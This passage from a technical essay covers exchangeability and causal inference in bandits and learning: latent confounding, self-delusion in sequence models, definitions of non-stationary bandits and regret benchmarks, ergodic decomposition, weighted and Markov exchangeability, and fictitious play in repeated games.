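This makes the principle of independent causal mechanisms precise, because "independent" now means that two unknown parameters are independent. Guo and colleagues prove a similar theorem for any number of variables that each take finitely many values, given a diagram of which variables influence which.

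They illustrate the condition with patients whose symptoms lead to a doctor's diagnosis. Suppose that either 20 or 80 percent of a hospital's patients have a certain symptom, with equal probability, and that diagnoses match the symptom 90 percent of the time. A patient with the symptom then has a 90 percent chance of a positive diagnosis, whatever symptoms the other patients have, so the condition holds when predicting the effect from the cause. It fails when predicting the cause from the effect. A patient with a positive diagnosis has a 90 percent chance of having the symptom, but a second patient's positive diagnosis raises this to 94 percent because it suggests that the symptom is common in this hospital.

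Data from a single hospital can't reveal the causal direction. Once the hospital's own rate is fixed, the pairs are i.i.d., and both directions fit their joint distribution equally well. Guo and colleagues show that data from many groups, each with its own parameters, can reveal the direction, provided that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure.

This doesn't solve the researcher's problem. Suppose hospitals with the first doctor's habits have either 20 or 80 percent mild cases. A patient on the new drug has a 76 percent chance of recovering, but this rises to about 78 percent if another patient in the same hospital also got the new drug, and falls to about 73 percent if the other patient got the old one. The condition fails, and it also fails when drug and recovery swap roles. The researcher can take this as a warning of a possible hidden factor. But Guo and colleagues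 note that their method can't distinguish among models with hidden confounders, so the researcher still can't recover the rates of 60 and 70 percent.

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, add more hidden variables for each observation to this approach. They argue that most real pairs of cause and effect fit an exchangeable model better than an i.i.d. one. To test this, they trained a neural network only on artificial data from their model and had it pick the cause in the Tübingen dataset, which contains 108 real pairs such as the altitude and temperature of cities. The network performed about as well as other leading methods. This supports their model as a description of such data, but choosing between two directions assumes that no hidden factor drives both variables.

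### When long records don't help

A doctor who sees each patient only once has little chance to learn how that patient would respond to another drug. Longer histories don't always solve this problem, even in a latent bandit, where a patient's hidden state stays the same from round to round. Kausik and colleagues prove that if whoever chose the recorded actions used the hidden state, two latent bandits with completely different hidden structures can produce the same distribution of records. No method can then tell them apart, even with infinitely many infinitely long histories.

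Suppose half the patients always take drug A, the other half always take drug B, and all of them do well. Perhaps every patient responds to both drugs. Or perhaps each patient responds to only one, and a doctor who knows their genetic makeup always prescribes the right one. The records are the same in both cases, but in the second, switching a patient to the other drug would be a serious mistake.

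The lemma is more striking than this example because every combination of context and action still appears in the data with substantial probability, and the best action in one of the two bandits earns nothing in the other. Kausik and colleagues prove the same result when the contexts depend on the hidden state or on each other. Their method therefore needs unconfounded records, such as those from randomised trials or A/B tests, where a website shows visitors different versions at random.

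The lemma shows that no method works for every set of confounded records. Some sets may still be useful, but to use them a researcher needs some further knowledge of how people chose the actions.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

The doctor's choice of drug is evidence about the patient. A learner that imitates the doctor can go wrong by treating its own choices as the same kind of evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this error in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item from the items so far. Such a model can predict an expert's actions, and it can also act in the expert's place by sampling from those predictions.

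In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's behaviour correctly predicts that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Suppose the model has to act without knowing where the prize is. It samples a box to open and adds this choice to its history. In the training data, the prize was always in the opened box, so when the model conditions on its own choice, it predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is 1/2. If a frog appears instead, the model has observed something to which it gave probability zero.

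Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Write $s$ for the hidden state, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what follows. The model's update and the correct one differ by a single factor:

$$P(s\mid a,o)\propto P(s)\,P(o\mid s,a)\,P(a\mid s),\qquad P(s\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(s)\,P(o\mid s,a).$$

Pearl's notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the action is an intervention from outside, not influenced by the hidden state. The factor $P(a\mid s)$ describes how the expert chooses. It belongs in the update when the expert acted, but not when the model sampled the action without knowing $s$. Without this factor, opening box 1 leaves the probability that the prize is there at 1/2, and only seeing what is inside changes it.

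The same error is possible in the drug example. Suppose a model trained on the doctor's full case files, including the severity, gives a patient of unknown severity the new drug:

| | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patient is a mild case | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of recovery | 76% | 60% |
| Chance of a mild case after a recovery | 95% | 67% |

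The delusion can also reinforce itself. Suppose the model treats the same patient over several visits and sees the results only at the end. At the first visit, it chooses the new drug with probability 0.5. If it does, it then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the case being mild and chooses the new drug again with probability 0.82. After choosing the new drug twice, it chooses it a third time with probability about 0.89, although it has learned nothing about the patient.

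A Bayesian gambler doesn't make this mistake, because the gambler's policy cancels out of the update. Ortega and colleagues observe that control theory and reinforcement learning also avoid it, by using actions only to select which distribution applies. Piermont and Teper do the same by putting the actions in a subscript.

With the corrected update, imitation becomes a sensible way to learn. The model draws a possible state from its current beliefs and does what the expert would do in that state. This is Thompson's rule, which Ortega and colleagues derive by treating actions as interventions. Under broad conditions, the model's behaviour converges to the expert's.

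The correction requires knowing the causal order. If opening a box caused the prize to be in it, the choice would determine where the prize is, and the original prediction would be right. A joint distribution over choices and outcomes doesn't contain the causal order, so a model trained only on such data cannot compute the effect of an intervention. But when the model's observations include the hidden state or reveal it, conditioning and intervening give the same predictions. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train models to distinguish the two, using different error signals for observations and for the model's own actions.

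They extend the warning to systems that choose actions by conditioning on a goal. Suppose someone asks a model trained on the doctor's records which drug the doctor probably gave, assuming that the patient recovers, and then follows the answer. Of the 650 patients who recovered, 380 took the new drug, so the model picks the new drug, which is the worse one, 58 percent of the time. Assuming recovery raises the probability of a mild case from 50 to 62 percent, but wanting a patient to recover is no evidence about how ill the patient is. If the doctor had chosen by tossing a coin, the model would pick the new drug 46 percent of the time.

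## Slot machines whose payout rates change

Liu and colleagues use a bandit with two slot machines to show that a changing payout rate is surprisingly hard to define. Machine A pays 80 percent of the time. Machine B is either on, when every play wins, or off, when every play loses. The casino first sets B by tossing a fair coin. Before each later round, with probability $q$, it tosses the coin again to reset B. The gambler knows all this but can't see whether B is on.

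If $q$ is 0, B stays on or off forever, and a single play reveals which. If $q$ is between 0 and 1, B's results aren't exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends on its order. With $q=0.2$, for example, B's setting changes between rounds with probability 0.1, so the gambler gives win-win-loss a probability of 0.045 but win-loss-win only 0.005. De Finetti's theorem therefore doesn't provide a fixed payout rate for B.

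### One bandit under two descriptions

Researchers usually call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distribution changes over time. Suppose $q=1$, so that the casino resets B before every round. B's payout rate is then 1 in some rounds and 0 in others, which makes the bandit non-stationary. But B's results have the same distribution as independent tosses of a fair coin, so we can also describe B as a machine with a constant payout rate of 1/2, which makes the bandit stationary.

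The same difficulty arises with other machines. The usual definition allows any sequence of distributions that makes the rewards independent once the sequence is known. One can always choose, for each round, the distribution that gives probability 1 to the reward that occurs. Even an ordinary slot machine then has a "reward distribution" that changes whenever a win follows a loss.

### A definition based on observable rewards

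Liu and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't mention hidden distributions. Write $R_{t,a}$ for the reward that machine $a$ would pay in round $t$. A bandit is stationary if, for every list of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and any two lists of distinct rounds,

$$(R_{t_1,a_1},\dots,R_{t_n,a_n})\quad\text{and}\quad(R_{t'_1,a_1},\dots,R_{t'_n,a_n})$$

have the same joint distribution. The probabilities may depend on which machines the gambler plays, but not on when. With $q=0.2$, B wins in both rounds 1 and 2 with probability 0.45, but in both rounds 1 and 3 with probability 0.41, so the bandit is non-stationary. With $q=1$ both probabilities are 1/4, and the bandit is stationary however anyone describes it.

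Each list contains only one reward per round, so a gambler could observe every reward in a given list. For an infinite table of rewards, the condition is equivalent to across-marginal exchangeability, the symmetry that Piermont and Teper require when actions and rewards move together.

Two bandits are indistinguishable if, under every policy, each history is equally probable in both. Liu and colleagues prove that a bandit is stationary exactly when it is indistinguishable from some bandit whose rows of rewards are exchangeable.

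If the rows are exchangeable, timing doesn't matter, so the bandit is stationary. To prove the converse, we build a new table from a stationary bandit. The first row takes A's reward from round 1 and B's from round 2, the second takes A's from round 3 and B's from round 4, and so on. The new rows are exchangeable because reordering them only changes which rounds the rewards come from, and by stationarity this doesn't affect their joint distribution. A gambler who plays A and then B in the new table sees A's old reward from round 1 and B's from round 4. By stationarity, these have the same joint distribution as the rewards the gambler would have seen in the old table, A's from round 1 and B's from round 2. The same argument works for every fixed list of actions, and so for every policy.

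Calling a bandit stationary only if its own rows are exchangeable would be simpler but too strict. Liu and colleagues give nearly the same counterexample as Piermont and Teper, two fair coins that are independent in odd rounds and always match in even ones. The rows aren't exchangeable, but a gambler who sees one coin per round can't distinguish this bandit from a pair of fully independent coins. The simpler definition would still class the first bandit as non-stationary and the second as stationary. Liu and colleagues use the simpler definition in their work on predictive sampling.

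Piermont and Teper had already proved a very similar theorem about a gambler's beliefs. The newer contribution is using the condition to test how people measure and design learners.

### Benchmarks of 0.9 and 0.8 for the same problem

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the total reward of some benchmark minus the learner's expected total. With fixed payout rates, the usual benchmark is someone who knows the rates and always plays the best machine. Liu and colleagues show that two popular benchmarks for changing rates give misleading results for machines A and B.

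Dynamic regret compares the learner with someone who always knows the current reward distributions. This person plays B when it is on and A when it is off, and so earns $0.9T$ on average over $T$ rounds, whatever $q$ is. But if $q=1$, nobody without that knowledge can do better than always playing A, which earns $0.8T$. The best possible gambler therefore has a regret of $0.1T$, which looks like a steady failure to learn. If we instead describe B as having a constant rate of 1/2, the benchmark is $0.8T$ and the same gambler has no regret.

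Weak regret compares the learner with someone who always plays the machine that is best in the long run. For any $q$ above 0 that machine is A, so the benchmark is $0.8T$. This is too low when B changes rarely. Suppose $q=0.01$ and a gambler plays B until it loses, then plays A forty times before trying B again. This gambler earns about 0.88 per round in the long run, so the regret is negative. A learner with a small positive regret could therefore still be doing badly.

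Liu and colleagues suggest a benchmark that knows all past rewards of both machines, including those from before the gambler arrived. It plays B after a round in which B would have won, provided that this is better than playing A. Its average reward is $0.9-q/4$ if $q$ is below 0.4, and 0.8 otherwise:

| $q$ | Knows the current rates | Always plays the best long-run machine | Knows all past rewards |
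|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8975 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only the last column moves smoothly between the right answers for the two stationary cases, $q=0$ and $q=1$.

This benchmark can still be misleading, because it uses both machines' past rewards. Suppose that in every even round, A pays exactly when A and B gave different results in the round before, and that all other results are independent fair tosses. The gambler sees only one result per round, so every result looks like a fair toss, and no strategy can earn more than 0.5 per round on average. But the two results from the round before determine A's result in every even round, so the benchmark earns 0.75 on average in those rounds. Liu and colleagues avoid such cases by claiming consistency with the usual benchmark only when the rows are exchangeable.

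Newer work mostly still uses hidden rates. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) compares a learner with the best action for each parameter in an unknown sequence. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, also compare a learner with someone who knows the current distributions. In one of their examples, the two machines' rates in each round are either 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4, with equal probability and independently of the past. A gambler who doesn't know the current rates does best by always playing the first machine, which earns an average of 0.35 per round, but the benchmark is 0.4. By Liu and colleagues' definition this bandit is stationary, since the gambler sees only independent tosses with rates of 0.35 and 0.30.

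### When to play the changing machine

After a win on B, the next play of B also wins unless the setting has changed, which happens with probability $q/2$. Playing B again is therefore better than playing A only if

$$1-\frac q2>0.8,\quad\text{or}\quad q<0.4.$$

B has a 0.9 chance of paying out again if $q=0.2$, but only a 0.7 chance if $q=0.6$. In the second case, the gambler should switch to A even though B has just paid out.

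If $q$ is above 0.4, no past result can make B better than A, and the gambler should never play it. A value below 0.4 doesn't automatically make B worth trying, since the first play wins only half the time. After a win, the gambler should stay until B loses, and the expected length of the winning run, including the first win, is $2/q$. Each win earns 0.2 more than A's average and each loss earns 0.8 less. With no limit on the number of plays, the expected gain from trying B is

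$$\tfrac12(-0.8)+\tfrac12\left(0.2\cdot\tfrac2q-0.8\right)=\frac{0.2}{q}-0.8,$$

which is positive only if $q<0.25$. Between 0.25 and 0.4, a gambler who has just won on B should play it again but shouldn't have tried it in the first place.

Researchers have adapted Thompson sampling to changing machines by discounting old rewards, using only recent ones, or restarting after an apparent change. Liu and colleagues point out that these versions still play a machine whenever its sampled current rate is the highest. Since the casino may just have reset B, these versions give B a probability of at least $0.5q$ of being on, and play it at least that often. At $q=1$ they play B half the time and earn 0.65 per round instead of 0.8. If the same machine is described as having a constant rate of 1/2, the original rule never plays it. So the rule's choices depend on how the machine is described, even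 when both descriptions give every history the same probability.

The loss can be much larger. In another example by Liu and colleagues, one coin pays a dollar 99 percent of the time, and each of many other coins always wins or always loses. In each round, the casino replaces each of these other coins with probability 0.99, drawing from a supply in which only 1 percent are winners. With enough of them, Thompson sampling's random draws nearly always rate at least one as a winner, so it rarely plays the first coin. It earns at most 2 cents per round on average, while always playing the first coin would earn 99 cents.

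Their alternative, predictive sampling, draws a sequence of all future rewards from the gambler's beliefs. It then calculates each machine's expected payout now, given those rewards, and plays the machine with the highest. If the gambler has no record of B, a sampled win for B in the next round gives it a $1-q/2$ chance of winning now. When $q$ is above 0.4, this chance is less than 0.8, so the rule always plays A, as it should. When $q$ is below 0.4, the rule initially plays B half the time, which is still too often if $q$ is between 0.25 and 0.4.

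Predictive sampling matches Thompson sampling when the rows are exchangeable. It earned more than Thompson sampling in all the changing environments that Liu and colleagues simulated, but when A's rate is 0.9, they proved this advantage only for $q$ above 0.85.

A machine that pays little is sometimes worth playing because it reveals what other machines will pay later. Song and colleagues construct a bandit made of independent pairs of rounds. In the first round of each pair, either machine 1 or machine 2 pays 1, with equal probability. Machine 3 pays 1/2, 1/4 or 1/6, and the amount reveals which of the three machines will pay 1 in the second round. Playing machine 3 first earns about 1.31 per pair on average, while guessing in both rounds earns about 0.83.

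Their method weighs the immediate reward against information about which machines will be best later, and it learned to play machine 3. Thompson sampling did not, because machine 3 is never the best choice in the first round. Predictive sampling would not prefer machine 3 either, because in any future it samples, that machine's reward is at most 1/2, the expected reward of machines 1 and 2.

### A hidden sequence of rates

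If the gambler's beliefs don't justify one fixed rate, the obvious replacement is a sequence of rates, one for each round, and a rule for how they change. Each of B's rates is 0 or 1, and its rule has one parameter, $q$.

This is often the most practical choice. It turns a vague belief that machines change into definite predictions, and it can include a known cause, such as a casino that resets its machines. It also works where no fixed table of rewards exists, as in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (2026), where the learner's actions change a hidden state that affects later rewards. Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't cover such problems because it starts from a fixed table.

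But de Finetti's theorem doesn't justify a hidden sequence the way it justifies a fixed rate. The theorem derives a single mixing measure from the gambler's beliefs, whereas one set of beliefs about a changing machine can fit many hidden sequences, some of them useless. In *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014) describe an observer of a fair coin who treats the whole endless list of results as the unknown parameter. The observer's beliefs about this parameter converge to the truth as the results come in, but the next toss always remains a 50–50 guess.

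So a hidden sequence seems fine for making predictions, but a poor basis for deciding whether a bandit is stationary or how well a gambler has played.

### The ergodic decomposition

The word "stationary" has two uses that are easy to confuse. In probability theory, a process is stationary if its probabilities don't change when the whole sequence shifts by one round. B's results are stationary in this sense for every $q$, even though the bandit is non-stationary when $q$ is between 0 and 1.

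Suppose the gambler knows nothing about $q$ except that it is above 0, and plays B forever. The share of rounds in which the result differs from the one before will approach $q/2$. The gambler can therefore treat $q$ as a latent parameter and learn it from this long-run frequency, much as de Finetti's gambler learns a payout rate. The share of wins can't be used to learn $q$, because it will approach 1/2 whatever $q$ is.

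The ergodic decomposition theorem generalises de Finetti's theorem. A stationary process is ergodic if the long-run frequency of every block of results, such as win-loss-win, is certain to equal the block's probability. Every belief that is a stationary process is a unique mixture of ergodic processes. If the belief is also exchangeable, the ergodic processes are i.i.d., which gives de Finetti's theorem. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) describes both theorems as cases of one pattern, in which a process with some symmetry is a mixture of the simplest processes with the same symmetry.

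Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that a Bayesian observer's predictions for the next result become close to those of someone who knows the ergodic process, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, though these exceptions may never stop. In their example, a war breaks out in each period with probability 1/2. Otherwise the economy is good or bad, depending in some fixed but unknown way on how long peace has lasted. Peace will always eventually last longer than ever before, though this happens less and less often. Each time, the observer has to guess whether the economy will be good or bad, while someone who knows the pattern does not.

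The theorem is less useful to a gambler because it assumes a passive observer. Someone who gives up on B after one loss will never learn how often it changes, and a policy that responds to results affects which blocks appear in the record. The assumption of stationarity also excludes machines that wear out, or that pay early to draw players in. The parameter can also be enormous, because it must specify the frequency of every possible block. *Bayesian inference for stationary data on finite state spaces* (2017) therefore looks for a manageable way to describe a useful subset of ergodic processes.

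### Weighted exchangeability

Sometimes the gambler knows how a machine's odds change but not what they were originally. Suppose a casino doubles a machine's odds of winning on holidays. A machine that normally pays half the time then pays 2/3 of the time, and one that normally pays 1/4 of the time pays 2/5. Results from the two kinds of day aren't exchangeable, because a win on a holiday and a loss on an ordinary day is twice as probable as a loss on a holiday and a win on an ordinary day. The gambler can correct for this difference.

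Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, study beliefs of this kind. A sequence is weighted exchangeable if its joint probability has the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\lambda_1(x_1)\cdots\lambda_n(x_n)\;g_n(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are given and reordering the results doesn't change $g_n$. In the example, $\lambda_i(1)$ is 2 on holidays, and all other weights are 1.

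The corresponding version of de Finetti's theorem would make such a belief a mixture of independent sequences, in which one unknown distribution and the known weights determine each round's odds. In 1988, Steffen Lauritzen found that, for wins and losses, the theorem holds for every belief with the given weights if and only if the ratios of each round's smaller weight to its larger weight add up to infinity.

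The holiday machine meets the condition, since each ratio is 1/2 or 1. The theorem can fail if the weights become too lopsided. Barber and colleagues give the example of a sequence with exactly one win, which comes in round $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$. It is weighted exchangeable with $\lambda_i(1)=2^{-i}$ and $\lambda_i(0)=1$, and the ratios sum to only 1. No mixture of independent sequences with these weights could guarantee exactly one win. Barber and colleagues also found the exact condition when the number of possible rewards is finite, but not when it is infinite. *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) adds approximate results for finite sequences.

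Weighted exchangeability keeps a single parameter that the gambler can learn from all the rounds together, so it suits holidays, seasons and announced changes. But the gambler must know the weights in advance, and no weights work for B when $q$ is between 0 and 1. With $q=0.2$, win-win-loss is nine times as probable as win-loss-win, so the weight of a win relative to a loss would have to be nine times as large in round 2 as in round 3. But loss-win-loss is only one ninth as probable as loss-loss-win, which would require the relative weight to be one ninth as large in round 2 as in round 3.

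### Prediction without a hidden rate

The gambler can also do without any parameter and use only predictive probabilities. If the last play of B was $k$ rounds ago, B's chance of winning now is

$$\frac{1+(1-q)^k}{2}\ \text{ after a win}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-(1-q)^k}{2}\ \text{ after a loss.}$$

With $q=0.2$, after a win B has a 0.9 chance of paying out in the next round, 0.82 in the round after that and about 0.76 in the third. A gambler who has been away from B for two rounds and has only one play left should therefore choose A, even if B paid out when last played. With many plays left, B is still the better choice, because a win would probably be the start of a run.

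The gambler needs only these probabilities to compare policies, and they are the same under every description of the machine. When $q=1$, B has a 1/2 chance of paying out after any history, so it no longer matters whether B's rate "really" changes.

The disadvantage of working with predictions alone is that they don't determine which probabilities to adopt. Exchangeability reduces a long history to a few counts, but without a symmetry like this the gambler may need a separate opinion about every history. The formula for B is short only because it is derived from the assumption that a casino resets the machine. It therefore seems hard to arrive at predictions without hidden rates, even though the gambler can discard the rates afterwards.

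With enough data, a learner might be able to make predictions without specifying any hidden states. Liu and colleagues suggest training a neural network to generate possible future rewards directly. Song and colleagues train a network to predict both the rewards and which machines will be best in later rounds. However, the training data must show which machine is best in every round, so whoever prepares the data still has to know the hidden rates.

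## Opponents who respond to earlier moves

In each round, two gamblers choose at the same time between two slot machines. Machine A pays 2 dollars and machine B pays 1, but a machine pays nothing if both gamblers choose it. Each gambler's best choice depends on the other's, so each has to predict a person who may be watching and adapting.

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is a standard model of how people might learn from an opponent's earlier moves. In this model, a player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the next move, and chooses the best reply. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (2022) describes such players as forming beliefs about their opponents' strategies "as if they are stationary". In de Finetti's terms, they treat the opponent's moves as exchangeable.

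### Taking turns

Suppose the opponent has played A, B, A, B, A, B. A fictitious player with a uniform prior gives A a probability of (3+1)/(6+2), or 1/2, on the next move. Playing A is then worth 1 dollar on average and playing B 50 cents, so the player chooses A. The opponent also plays A, and neither gets anything.

Playing more rounds doesn't help the fictitious player. A is the better reply whenever the opponent's probability of playing A is below 2/3, and against an alternating opponent the estimate of that probability stays close to 1/2. The fictitious player therefore keeps playing A, and gets 2 dollars in one round and nothing in the next, an average of 1 dollar. A player who adapted to the alternation would alternately get 2 dollars and 1 dollar, an average of 1.50 dollars.

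Two players who use fictitious play can't keep taking turns, even if they start out doing so. After ten rounds of alternation, each has seen the other play A five times, so both choose A in the eleventh round and collide.

Hilary Putnam had criticised Carnap's inductive rules for the same weakness. He compared them to learning machines "of very low power", which can learn that about nine tenths of the balls are red but not that every second ball is red. Huttegger, in *Pattern Learning* (2017), finds it a little ironic that Carnap and his collaborators could have answered at once if they had known de Finetti's work better, because partial exchangeability already offered a way to learn patterns without giving up symmetry entirely.

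### Markov exchangeability

A learner can count what follows each move instead of counting the moves themselves. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, the opponent played A after each of the first two B's. If the learner puts a separate uniform prior on what follows each move, the probability that A comes next is (2+1)/(2+2), or 3/4. Playing B is now worth 75 cents and playing A is worth 50 cents, so the learner plays B and avoids the collision.

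This learner treats the opponent's moves as the states of a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The gambler who believes in streaks also assumes a Markov chain, but one with known transition probabilities. Someone facing a new opponent usually doesn't know them.

Markov exchangeability is the symmetry that justifies modelling an opponent with unknown transition probabilities. A belief is Markov exchangeable if it gives equal probability to any two sequences that have the same first state and the same number of transitions between each pair of states. For example, AABAB and ABAAB must have the same probability because both start with A and contain one step from A to A, two from A to B and one from B to A. AAABB also has three As and two Bs, but its probability can differ because it has two steps from A to A, one from A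 to B and one from B to B. Every exchangeable belief is Markov exchangeable, but some Markov exchangeable beliefs are not exchangeable.

Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved the matching representation theorem. They called the condition partial exchangeability, the name de Finetti had used for symmetry among trials of the same kind. Suppose that a sequence starts in a known state and is certain to return to it infinitely often, a property called recurrence. The belief is then Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains:

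$$P(x_2,\dots,x_n\mid x_1)=\int p(x_1,x_2)\,p(x_2,x_3)\cdots p(x_{n-1},x_n)\,dQ(p).$$

Here $p(i,j)$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The latent parameter is the whole table of these probabilities, and $Q$ is the learner's prior over such tables.

The theorem is closely related to the stacks of envelopes that statisticians use for bandit problems. Each state has its own stack, and each envelope contains the state that followed one visit, in order of the visits. For the sequence AABAB, A's stack holds A, B, B and B's stack holds A. Swapping the first two envelopes in A's stack produces ABAAB, the other sequence with the same transitions.

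De Finetti conjectured that a recurrent sequence is a mixture of Markov chains exactly when the order within each stack is irrelevant. Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002) proved this directly in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*. De Finetti's 1938 theorem gives each stack its own unknown distribution, which is the set of transition probabilities out of the corresponding state. An opponent's habits after A and after B are therefore two unknown distributions, like the payout rates of two machines.

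A version of Johnson's postulate then leads to a prediction rule. Fortini and Petrone recount Sandy Zabell's derivation, which gives

$$P(j\text{ next}\mid i\text{ now})=\frac{n_{ij}+a_{ij}}{n_i+\sum_k a_{ik}},$$

where $n_{ij}$ counts the steps from $i$ to $j$, $n_i$ counts all the steps out of $i$, and the $a$'s are positive constants. This amounts to an independent Dirichlet prior for each state. With every constant equal to 1, it gives the 3/4 in the example.

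### Why the states must recur

Suppose someone is certain that an opponent will play A exactly twice and then B forever. This belief is Markov exchangeable, because no other sequence that starts with A has the same transitions. But it isn't a mixture of Markov chains. A chain that stays at A with probability $r$ gives the sequence A, A, B probability at most $r(1-r)$, which is at most 1/4, so no mixture of chains can make that sequence certain.

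Fortini and colleagues give an example with three states. The sequence starts with either A, B, A, A or A, A, B, A, with equal probability, and then stays at C forever. Both sequences contain the same transitions, so the belief is Markov exchangeable. But it is not a mixture of Markov chains, because in such a mixture a state that sometimes leads to C could lead there on its first visit, and here A leads to C only on its third.

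The same problem arises with a box that holds a fixed number of tickets. A's stack contains only finitely many envelopes, and the learner knows something about which one comes last. If the sequence keeps returning to every state it visits, no stack runs out.

Stationarity can replace recurrence as a condition. *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) covers finite Markov exchangeable sequences that are also stationary, meaning that their probabilities don't change when the whole sequence shifts by one step. It shows that any short stretch of such a sequence is close to a mixture of Markov chains. A learner who meets an opponent for a long but limited series of rounds can therefore still treat the opponent's habits as unknown transition probabilities, as an approximation.

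### Patterns and cycles

*Learning to Take Turns* (2003) studies the simplest extension of fictitious play that can recognise patterns, and shows how players who use it can spontaneously learn to take turns. If the two gamblers use such a rule and have alternated for ten rounds, the one who has just played A has seen the other switch from B to A four times out of four. That gambler expects A next with probability 5/6, and so plays B. The other has seen four switches out of four from A to B, expects B with probability 5/6, and so plays A. Both predictions are correct, which makes both gamblers more confident that the pattern will continue.

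In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning*, Huttegger calls this kind of rule Markov fictitious play and bases it on Markov exchangeability. He argues that, with suitable changes to the symmetry, a learner can in principle recognise any finite pattern. For instance, a learner that counts what follows each single move will miss the repeating pattern A, A, B, B, because A is followed by A and B equally often. If it counts what follows each pair of moves instead, it can recognise the pattern, because each pair is always followed by the same move.

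The drawback is the number of states. Three possible moves and a memory of five rounds give 243 states, and the learner needs experience with each one that matters. The learner also has to choose a memory length in advance or spread a prior over several lengths. Symmetry doesn't determine that choice, just as exchangeability doesn't determine whether a gambler should describe plays as wins or flip-wins.

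**The Shapley game.** Huttegger illustrates cycling play with a game that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley used in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail to converge. One version is rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. In this version, a fictitious player chooses the move that beats the opponent's most frequent move so far.

Suppose one player has mostly played paper and the other answers with scissors. The first player keeps losing until scissors becomes the second player's most frequent move, then switches to rock. The second player then loses until rock has overtaken paper in the first player's record, and switches to paper. Each run of the same move has to outweigh the whole earlier record, so the runs get longer. Eventually each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and the frequencies never converge.

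A learner who watches without playing could do well by predicting that each player will repeat their last move. This prediction fails only when a run ends, which happens less and less often. But no Markov chain on single moves with fixed transition probabilities fits the whole sequence, because the average length of the chain's runs would not keep growing.

The cycle also shows that each player is wrong to treat the other's actions as exchangeable, since both change their behaviour in response to what they see. If the reward for losing is −1 instead of 0, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the frequencies converge. The players' beliefs about each other are still false before then, but the error does less damage.

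A Bayesian might avoid the error by giving some probability to the opponent's actual policy, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard when both players are Bayesians, because each prior has to cover a player whose behaviour depends on a prior of the same kind. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best replies to a wide range of priors over the class itself. Even then, a Bayes-optimal player in an unknown environment can fail to play well in the long run. But players who use Thompson sampling converge to near-equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing policy alone.

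### Actions that change the state

So far the learner has only predicted the opponent. If its moves affect what the opponent does next, it also has to consider those effects. Suppose that in each round the learner and the opponent each choose to share or cheat. If both share, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent shares in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

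Cheating earns a higher reward than sharing whatever the opponent does in the current round. A fictitious player and a Markov fictitious player therefore always cheat, however accurate their predictions are. After the first round, each gets a reward of 1 per round, while a learner who always shared would get 3.

The usual measure of regret doesn't reveal this mistake. It compares the learner's total with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. A learner who always cheats has no regret by this measure, because the opponent cheated in every later round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) instead compares the learner's total with what repeating one action would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it. By that measure, the learner's regret is about 2 per round. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of moves, a learner can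 see how the opponent reacts to each choice by repeating it for more rounds than the opponent remembers. Arora and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in 2012.

The copying opponent is a Markov decision process. In such a process, the current state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Here the state is the move the opponent is about to copy.

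If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, the belief is a mixture of Markov decision processes. Write $n(s,a,s')$ for the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ has led to state $s'$. The probability of a history is then

$$\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;\times\;\int\prod_{s,a,s'}p(s'\mid s,a)^{\,n(s,a,s')}\,dQ(p),$$

where $h_t$ is everything the learner has seen before choosing $a_t$, including the current state. The policy's factors again stay outside the integral, so they cancel when the learner updates. Apart from those factors, two histories with the same first state and the same counts must be equally probable. This is the symmetry that replaces across-marginal exchangeability when actions change a state.

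An appendix to *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends Diaconis and Freedman's result by giving a necessary and sufficient condition, based on these counts, for an environment to be a mixture of Markov decision processes. The proof uses one policy to generate an infinite sequence of state–action pairs and applies the theorem for Markov chains to the pairs.

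Besides symmetry, the theorem assumes that the learner observes the state and that rewards are a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes more, since it posits an unknown Markov decision process from the start.

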